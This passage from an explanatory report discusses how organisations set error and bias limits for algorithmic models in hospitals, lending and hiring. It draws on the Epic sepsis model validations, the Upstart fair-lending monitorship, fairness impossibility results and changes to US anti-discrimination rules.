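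Regulators have less control once a product is in use. More than 1,500 AI devices had FDA authorisation by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, and nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy to the FDA's database of adverse events. The agency does expect manufacturers to have a strategy for detecting changes in performance, and it has asked the public how to measure them (Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* summarises the request). So a device that passed at 87% could fall to 80% without breaching any limit, unless the manufacturer or hospital has set one.

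Error limits will be harder to define for generative AI, because a paragraph of advice can be partly right. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that would assess the risk of generative AI medical devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach. A hospital board could use the same two criteria to decide which of its systems need the strictest limits.

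### A sepsis model that spread without one

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The FDA had not reviewed it, and no published trial had set a minimum accuracy for it.

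The best-known independent test came three years later, when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked back at 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model ranked patients. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

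At a cut-off within Epic's recommended range, the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It found only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics. A hospital could have tested the model on its own patients before any doctor saw an alert, and if it had required even 50% sensitivity, it would have rejected the model at that cut-off.

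Those figures describe the first version of the product, whose results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites studies with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The first version used the same weights at every hospital, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so it partly detected sepsis that doctors already suspected. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version dates from November 2022, and each hospital trains it on its own patients.

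*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The scores came from live use, after the new version had replaced the old one for alerts. The new version did better at every site.

| | First version | Second version |
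|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The researchers chose the 60% sensitivity in the table to compare sites, and they mention no limit that a hospital had agreed. To reach 60%, Michigan needed a cut-off score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases without knowing it. Even with the right cut-offs, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

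The sensitivity figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available, because the new model is unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%. The researchers also identified sepsis partly by the tests and antibiotics that doctors ordered, so they could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

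Wong and colleagues report that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Some of those still using the first version may get acceptable results, but without an agreed limit they are not obliged to check.

### Lending: are the risks in the right order, and are they the right size?

Lenders also use the AUC, which for a credit model is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good payer. The lender with 10,000 applicants can estimate it from two cut-offs. Its model flags 70% of defaulters and 20% of good payers at one cut-off, and 85% and 35% at the other. Joining those points on a graph gives an AUC of about 0.79. Many lenders quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is twice the AUC minus one, or 0.58 here. Another common measure,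 the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the widest gap, across all cut-offs, between the shares of defaulters and good payers that the model flags. The gap is 50 percentage points at both of these cut-offs.

The AUC does not show whether the model's probabilities are right. Suppose a fault doubled everyone's predicted risk. The ranking of applicants would stay the same, so the AUC would not change, but a lender that refuses anyone above 9% would start refusing people whose real risk was between 4.5% and 9%. Lenders therefore also check calibration by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones.

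Lenders usually compare predicted and actual defaults within bands of borrowers with similar predicted risk. If 2,000 borrowers each had a predicted risk of 4%, the lender would expect 80 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, a result as high as 104 would occur less than 1% of the time. But one factory closure can push dozens of borrowers into default together, so a simple statistical test that assumes independence will raise too many alarms in a bad year. A lender can partly allow for this by checking whether the excess defaults are spread across all bands or concentrated in one town or one type of customer.

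Most common thresholds are rules of thumb. Analysts often call an AUC of 0.7 acceptable and 0.8 excellent. Those labels come from Hosmer and Lemeshow's *Applied Logistic Regression*, a general statistics textbook that does not derive them from the cost of a bad loan. Minimum Gini figures, such as 0.4, are industry custom. They can mislead because the result depends on who is in the sample. If a lender has already turned away the obviously risky applicants, the remaining borrowers are more alike and harder to rank, so the AUC tends to be lower on approved borrowers than on all applicants, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

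Some requirements do have a source, though they mostly cover how to check a model rather than how much error to allow. The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. At least once a year, these banks must compare actual default rates with predicted ones in each risk band, and investigate any result outside the expected range, which the bank defines. The European Central Bank's 2019 reporting instructions ask banks to compare a model's current AUC with its AUC when they first validated it. This comparison can detect a decline, but the instructions set no general pass mark. The regulation does set a minimum for the predicted default rate, 0.05% a year for most borrowers, to stop banks from assuming that anyone is almost risk-free.

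If defaults stay above the predictions, the regulation requires the bank to raise the predictions. It does not require the bank to lower predictions that stay too high, because overestimating defaults harms applicants rather than the bank's capital. Neither this regulation nor the American guidance on models limits wrongful refusals, so a board that wants a limit has to set its own.

Lenders also have to wait to find out how accurate a model is. They commonly count a loan as in default when the borrower is 90 days behind, and judge a model on defaults within a year of approval. A lender that changes its model in January will have made half a year's decisions by the summer, with only early signs of the model's accuracy, such as missed first payments.

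### Hiring: how well does a score predict the work?

Psychologists who study hiring use "validity" to mean how closely a score is related to later job performance. They usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. Real hiring tools fall well below 1. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined decades of research and estimated a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions. The estimates were 0.31 for tests of general mental ability and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

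Even scores with validities of 0.31 or 0.42 are useful when an employer has many applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs and 500 of them would do the work well. An employer that chose at random would hire about 100 good workers. Selecting on a score with a validity of 0.31 would raise that to about 135, and a validity of 0.42 would raise it to about 147. Most wrongful refusals are unavoidable because there are too few vacancies, so a board would learn more from a limit on the error rate among the people hired than from a limit on wrongful refusals.

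Employers can rarely measure validity properly, because they have no performance records for the people they rejected. If the employer above hires the 200 highest scorers, their scores will be fairly similar. A test with a true validity of 0.42 would show a correlation of only about 0.21 among them, and the employer might drop a good test. Researchers correct for this, but the correction is partly guesswork. An influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of mental ability tests at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues argued that such estimates had been corrected too much, because many of the underlying studies tested existing staff whom the employer had not selected using that test. Their estimate was 0.31, and most of the difference comes from different assumptions about people whose performance nobody observed.

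When four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, they wrote that no minimum correlation between test scores and job performance applied to every job. They generally treated a test as related to job performance if the correlation was statistically significant, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The correlation needed depends heavily on how many employees are studied. With 50 employees it has to be about 0.28, but with 500 about 0.09 is enough, and a test that weak is barely better than choosing at random. To allow for this, the agencies said they would closely review weak tests that excluded many more people from one group than another.

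Evidence on AI screening is encouraging, but most of it measures something other than job performance. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, came closest to observing rejected applicants. A technology company interviewed people a model had picked from their CVs, including some its human screeners would have turned down, and the interviewers did not know whether the model or the screeners had chosen them. The model's extra candidates did at least as well as the ones the screeners had picked. However, the study covered only one company and one kind of job, and the model learned from that company's own records.

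Language models can be less accurate than specialised tools. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models with a model built for hiring, using about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. The specialised model had an AUC of 0.85 and the best language model 0.77. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells the specialised model. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may well have closed.

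An AI can also conduct the interview and leave the hiring decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every decision. After AI interviews, 12% more applicants received an offer and 17% more were still in the job a month after starting. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with recruiters' past choices, because the experiment could have revealed worse hires and did not clearly do so. However, staying for a month is a weak measure of job performance.

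An employer that wants to set an error limit can collect the evidence itself. It can score every applicant with a new tool, hide the scores from the people making hiring decisions, and compare the scores of those hired with their performance reviews a year later. The people hired would have a wider spread of scores than if the tool had been used to select them. The employer could then require, for instance, that the correlation between scores and reviews be at least 0.2 with 95% confidence before anyone uses the tool. If the true correlation is 0.3, showing this would probably take several hundred new employees, and few employers hire that many for one job. Smaller employers would have to rely on a vendor's pooled results and ask how similar the jobs were to their own.

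### How the three fields compare

| | Who sets the number | Is it public? | When is the truth known? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device before sale | The manufacturer, often after talks with the regulator | Often, in trial reports and official summaries | During the trial | The regulator can refuse authorisation |
| Sepsis model in a hospital | The hospital, if anyone | No public limit found for Epic's model | Within days, for patients whom doctors treat | Whatever the hospital decides |
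| Credit model | The lender, with supervisors checking the method at some banks | Usually not | After about a year, for approved borrowers only | The lender recalibrates or rebuilds the model |
| Hiring tool | The vendor or the employer | Vendors publish some results but seldom a minimum | After months or years, for people hired | Usually nothing, unless someone brings a legal claim |

IDx-DR had an error limit because its maker could not sell it without evidence that would satisfy the FDA. How soon outcomes are known doesn't explain who sets firm limits. Hospitals could have checked the sepsis model within weeks, faster than any lender can check a credit model, and many did not. Nobody outside a lender or an employer normally has the FDA's power to block a model before it goes live, so the board has to create the same pressure. For example, it can refuse to release a new credit model until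 staff who did not build it have tested a locked version against figures agreed beforehand.

The eye trial also had specialists examine every patient, including those the software passed as clear, an advantage that is hard to reproduce in ordinary use. A clinic using the software today sends only flagged patients to a specialist, so it soon learns about false alarms but knows as little about missed cases as a lender does about wrongful refusals.

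## How is bias turned into a limit?

A model can stay within its error limit for applicants as a whole while most of its errors fall on one group, so a board also needs a limit on the differences between groups. The board first has to choose how to measure those differences, and the usual measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | Question |
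|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | One group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | How large is the gap in who gets the job or loan? |
| Statistical significance | *z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)] | Could chance alone have produced the gap? |
| Standardised mean difference | (One group's average − the other's average) ÷ the standard deviation for everyone | How far apart are the groups on something with many values, such as an interest rate? |
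| Equal error rates | Sensitivity and specificity are the same in each group | Do good payers face the same risk of refusal in every group? |
| Equal meaning of a score (calibration across groups) | At each score, the same share of each group defaults | Does a predicted risk of 9% mean 9% for everybody? |

In the formula for *z*, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *p* is the rate for both groups together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. If the true rates were equal, *z* would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time. The standard deviation measures how widely a set of values is spread. If women pay 14% interest on average and men 13%, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the standardised mean difference is 0.2.

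The impact ratio, *z* and the standardised mean difference need only a record of decisions. Error rates and calibration also need outcomes, which a lender does not have for the people it refused.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how American lenders test for discrimination. The regulated lenders all had a team and a procedure for it, but their measures and thresholds varied widely, partly because regulators had never specified any. One lender compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and considers a model low-risk if it does not widen the gap. A model that approved 75% of one group and 50% of another could pass that check if past defaults differed enough, and nobody would look for a model with a smaller gap.

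### A limit needs both a size and a degree of certainty

Suppose an employer's screening model passes 60% of men and 45% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule's legal future is doubtful, but an employer can still use 0.80 as an internal limit. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the guidelines that contain the rule unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, is close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

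How much the ratio of 0.75 shows depends on the number of applicants.

| Selection rates | Applicants in each group | Impact ratio | *z* | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 40 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.49 to 1.15 |
| 60% and 45% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.7 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| 60% and 57% | 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

With 40 applicants in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, it is almost certainly real, although the true ratio could still be slightly above 0.80. With 10,000, even a small gap of three percentage points is almost certainly real. If the limit were based only on statistical significance, a very large employer would nearly always breach it and a small one rarely would.

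A limit based only on the ratio of the groups' pass rates can flag a difference that is due to chance or miss a real one. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical study, showed that the rule can often lead to large errors in both directions. With 40 applicants from each group and a true pass rate of 50% for both, the ratio will fall below 0.80 by chance about 31% of the time. If the true rates are 60% and 45%, the true ratio is 0.75, but the measured ratio will be 0.80 or higher about 40% of the time.

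The employer should therefore use the ratio and *z* together. When the ratio is below its limit, the employer should act if *z* is above 2 and otherwise collect more data before drawing a conclusion. Similarly, under the guidelines, a gap too small to breach the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

The limit can be stricter than 0.80. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), an outside review of an American lending platform, investigated any significant gap with an impact ratio below 0.90 or, for interest rates, a standardised mean difference above 0.30. If the highest group's approval rate is 75%, raising the limit from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the lowest rate allowed for another group from 60% to 67.5%, a difference of 750 loans per 10,000 applicants in that group.

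An impact ratio can also hide a serious gap when most results are good. Suppose a hospital's model has 95% sensitivity for men and 90% for women. The ratio is about 0.95, but the model misses 10% of women who have the disease, twice the rate for men. For severe errors, a board should set its limit on the gap in error rates, for example a difference of no more than two percentage points in the share of cases missed.

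A model that meets one of these tests during development may still fail it in use. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that courts use the tests to look back at what a practice has done, whereas developers use them in advance as a target. Suppose a vendor adjusts its model until the ratio is 0.81 on its own data. With 1,000 applicants from each group in each hiring round, an employer will see a ratio below 0.80 in nearly four rounds out of ten, even if the true ratio for its applicants is also 0.81, so the vendor needs to aim well above the limit.

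### Why a board cannot demand every kind of equality

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied with figures that were also accurate, showing that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

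Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity, the miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. If *b* is the base rate, these quantities always satisfy:

False-alarm rate = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

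If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same miss rate, their false-alarm rates must differ. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with default base rates of 10% and 20%. It wants a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 70 | 140 |
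| Good payers the model flags | 70 | 140 |
| All good payers | 900 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 7.8% | 17.5% |

A good payer in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A. The lender could lower group B's false-alarm rate to 7.8% and keep precision at 50%, but the model would then miss 69% of that group's defaulters. It could instead keep the miss rate at 30%, but precision for group B would then rise to 69%, and refused applicants would no longer be equally likely to default in both groups.

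The British lender with 10,000 applicants has chosen equal error rates for its two age groups, perhaps without realising it. Because younger applicants default more often, 36% of the younger applicants it refuses would have defaulted, compared with 18% of the older ones. Older applicants could fairly object that the lender refuses them on weaker grounds.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: a score means the same risk in each group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in each group, and so is the average among people who don't. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. Equal base rates also remove the conflict in Chouldechova's formula, as does a precision of 100%, because there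 are then no false alarms.

These results rule out exact equality but allow small gaps. If the base rates were 10% and 11%, the false-alarm rates in the example would be 7.8% and 8.7%, so a board that accepted a gap of one percentage point could meet all its limits. The board should look at the base rates before deciding which limits are possible.

When they are far apart, the board has to decide which inequality does the most harm. Chouldechova notes that this depends on whether the people flagged are punished or helped. A loan applicant flagged by the model loses the loan, so the gap in wrongful refusals probably matters most. A patient flagged by a model gets care, so the gap in missed cases is more important.

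A score that means the same thing for every group is most valuable when a person reads it and acts on it. Researchers calibrated SCORE2, a European heart disease risk score, to average risk in each of four regions. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Dutch studies found that SCORE2 performed worse for patients of low socioeconomic status and those of non-Dutch origin. A doctor who sees only the score cannot tell that it is less reliable for one patient than for another.

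### How much accuracy should a lender give up for a smaller gap?

Many models can predict equally well overall while making their errors about different people. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that some models will therefore disadvantage a particular group more than other models do. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that in nearly all cases there is a less discriminatory alternative, which serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

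The commonest way to search for one, according to Black and colleagues, is to remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. A few firms train thousands of versions with different designs and pick the fairest whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Suppose a lender's search produces these models:

| | AUC | Impact ratio | Approvals per 10,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group |
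|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.790 | 0.86 | 6,450 |
| Model A | 0.790 | 0.87 | 6,525 |
| Model B | 0.783 | 0.91 | 6,825 |
| Model C | 0.772 | 0.94 | 7,050 |

A lender that will give up no accuracy has to choose model A, and its ratio barely changes. A lender that will give up 0.01 of AUC can choose model B, and one that will give up 0.02 can choose model C. The result therefore depends as much on how much accuracy the lender will give up as on the limit on the gap.

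*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three thresholds that firms use. Some firms accept an alternative model within one or two percentage points of the current model, and some accept one within the current model's confidence interval. Others accept one that is less accurate than the current model but better than an earlier version of their system.

Most of the firms that Black and colleagues heard about had no fixed threshold. Fair lending staff argued the point with model performance staff, and business executives could overrule the fair lending team. Some modellers insisted that a change of 0.000001 in AUC mattered. An interviewee from an outside firm pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% through drift before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept the same loss to reduce a gap between groups.

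That is a good argument against a threshold of zero, though it doesn't show that the two thresholds should be equal. A less accurate model will also drift, so the losses add up. A lender that retrains after accuracy falls 5% might reasonably accept a 2% loss for fairness. The board should set the figure before anyone sees the candidate models, because otherwise the people whose results suffer when accuracy falls will choose it case by case.

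Many lenders also make the search harder than it needs to be. They fear that using data on race to build a model would be unlawful discrimination, so they keep the data and the test results from the people who build it. One engineer said that modellers learned only that they had to change the model, not how to change it. Another firm lets its modellers use an automatic bias test but limits the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer applicants' race.

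### The dispute over Upstart

The fullest public account of such a search concerns Upstart, an American platform whose model approves and prices loans for banks and investors. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, objected that Upstart's use of applicants' education could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges. The two agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

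Relman Colfax did not find sufficient evidence that any single input acted as a stand-in for race, sex or age. But the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, and the gap was statistically significant. The gap alone did not show a breach of the law, and Relman Colfax often finds such gaps in other credit models. Upstart told National Mortgage News that the gap was "an industry-wide challenge" and blamed decades of racial inequity.

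The monitor then searched for alternatives by varying the model's inputs and settings. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, where lower is better, and focused on two candidates.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

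Both models improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and under Model 4, every tested group had a ratio of at least 0.90. The profit figures are only a rough guide because they are based on the assumption that Upstart's current model predicts perfectly.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax reasoned that nobody knows exactly how well a model will perform on new loans. The standard error of Upstart's average error score, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of test data to another, was 10 points. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, so in Relman Colfax's view it should also accept an alternative that was less than 10 points worse. Model 2 met that limit, but Model 4 did not.

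A separate experiment supported this view. An alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the next quarter. The experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and information from the later loans had influenced the choice of inputs, so the result is suggestive at best.

Upstart objected that the method was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Upstart compares two models on the same loans, so a run of unlucky loans affects both, and the comparison can detect much smaller differences. It also says that accuracy matters more to its business than to an ordinary bank's, because Upstart depends on outside investors.

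Upstart's method is better for finding which model is more accurate. But the monitor was asking whether the difference was large enough to matter, which a very precise comparison does not show. The monitor's range is not ideal either, because it shrinks with more testing. Relman Colfax calculated that it would be closer to 5 points with 15 rounds instead of five, and Model 2 would then only just have qualified. A board could avoid this problem by fixing in advance the loss it will accept, for instance 3% of expected profit.

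The last of the four reports, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the two sides never agreed. Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search, but it planned to use its newest method of reducing gaps mainly when the ratio was below 0.80, because of the cost. Upstart says its approach could substantially narrow approval gaps, but Relman Colfax did not validate this. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its testing.

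### When the model predicts the wrong thing

All these tests can miss a bias in the outcome that a model has learned to predict. The best-known example comes from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who studied an algorithm that chose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says they used data on 49,618 patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year.

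The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the hospital will spend $9,000 on the first and $7,000 on the second, who has more trouble getting appointments. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as healthier. American hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

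*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so testing it against its own target would not have revealed this bias. An impact ratio would also have missed it. Black patients were 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected, so they did not appear disadvantaged. Their share would have been 46.5% if the algorithm had treated equally ill patients equally, a figure *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

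Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one centre, and they later developed a fairer version, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. But any organisation can make the same mistake if it predicts something convenient instead of what it cares about. A hiring model trained on managers' ratings will score women lower if managers rate them lower for the same work, and it will look accurate when the employer checks it against those ratings.

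A limit on bias should therefore specify the outcome, and the organisation should check the model against a second outcome. The hospital could compare patients with the same score by their number of chronic conditions, and the employer could compare candidates with the same score by their later sales. A small sample can be enough for this check. The 2025 study of health care data tested a tool for choosing between outcomes using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

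### Bias in language models

Researchers usually test a language model for bias by changing a person's name or description and leaving everything else the same. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models tended to score women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower. The differences corresponded to about one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired. If that chance is normally 50%, the impact ratio would be between 0.94 and 0.98, which would not breach a limit of 0.80 or 0.90.

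Small differences between groups matter more when many employers use similar models. Bone and colleagues tested ten models and found that 21.7% of candidates in the worst-off demographic group were rejected by all ten, compared with 12.2% in the best-off group. The impact ratio for getting past at least one model is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule, yet candidates in the worst-off group were 78% more likely to be rejected by every model.

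Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave language models mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

Medical advice can vary in the same way. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 descriptions of the patient. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, the models recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

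An, Bowen and Omar tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their results may not hold for current ones. But the test is cheap to run and requires no data on outcomes or real applicants' race, so a lender or hospital can repeat it whenever a vendor updates a model. However, the test varies only the name, and real applications differ in other ways too. A model could ignore names and still reject more women because it penalises career breaks, so an employer also needs the impact ratio for its actual applicants.

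### Missing data, small groups and combined groups

Lenders often don't know their applicants' race, so many American lenders estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and address. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is then 75%.

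Such estimates can understate a gap. Suppose a lender actually approves 75% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. If a quarter of the people it classes as Black are white, and 5% of those it classes as white are Black, it will measure approval rates of about 74% for white applicants and 64% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86. Estimates can also overstate a gap, for instance if people whose surname and address make them easy to classify are poorer than the rest of their group. A lender that relies on estimates should set a stricter limit or check the estimates against a sample of applicants who volunteer their race.

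Some groups go untested. Relman Colfax did not assess Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. Black and colleagues found that lenders mostly tested for race and sex, although the law also covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. The board's report should list any untested groups so that directors don't mistake missing data for a good result.

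Employers may soon have less data too. In December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those reports covered employees, not applicants, but they gave companies a reason to collect the information.

Bias against small groups is hard to detect even with perfect data. If an employer's true pass rates are 60% and 45%, a significance test with 40 applicants in each group will miss the gap nearly three times in four. The test would need about 170 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A small employer can combine several years of results or ask its vendor to pool data from similar jobs. It can also have people review a sample of rejections from the small group, which may reveal a cause that doesn't show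 up in the statistics.

Separate limits for race and sex can miss a gap that affects a combination of the two. Suppose equal numbers of four groups apply for a job, and the model passes 62% of white women, 60% of white men, 60% of Black women and 48% of Black men. The impact ratio is 0.89 both for Black applicants compared with white applicants and for men compared with women, but it is 0.77 for Black men compared with white women.

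Testing every combination is not practical. Five racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 30 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average only about 33 people in each. If every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the employer should also expect one or two false alarms each time it runs all 30 tests, even if the model is fair. A better plan is to choose in advance a few combinations where there is reason for concern and apply the limit to those. The employer can scan the rest once a year and retest any large gap on new applicants before acting on it.

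## Can an organisation lawfully tolerate a measured disparity?

A bank's board may accept £30 million a year in losses on bad loans, but no board may choose to discriminate. Setting a limit on bias can look like a decision to allow discrimination up to that limit. If a lender promises to act once one group's approval rate falls below 90% of another's, an opposing lawyer will ask whether its board has authorised a shortfall of up to 10%.

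The law treats intentional discrimination differently from other causes of the same impact ratio. Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and no amount of it is lawful. An employer that set its model to mark down women could not defend itself by showing that the ratio stayed at 0.99. Age is the main exception. American lenders, for instance, may use it in a statistically sound credit score as long as elderly applicants don't lose points for it.

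An unintended disparity may be lawful if the organisation can justify it. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the three steps of an American hiring claim. The applicant first shows that a specific neutral practice has a statistically significant impact on a protected group. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would serve it equally well without the significant impact.

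This test sets no percentage at which a disparity becomes lawful. If similar steps apply to the lender that searched for fairer models, it would struggle to justify keeping its current model over model A, which was just as accurate and had a slightly smaller gap. It could more easily defend rejecting model C, which closed more of the gap but was noticeably less accurate.

### American lending after the change to Regulation B

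The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977 its implementing regulation, Regulation B, referred to an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

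The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the disparate-impact test for credit decisions in April 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), prohibits neutral criteria only if they act as proxies designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

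Suppose a personal loan model uses how long an applicant has lived at one address, and this lowers one ethnic group's approval rate from 75% to 65% without making the model more accurate. The lender would have risked a claim under the old regulation, but under the CFPB's new reading it breaks the Act only if it chose the input to help or harm the group.

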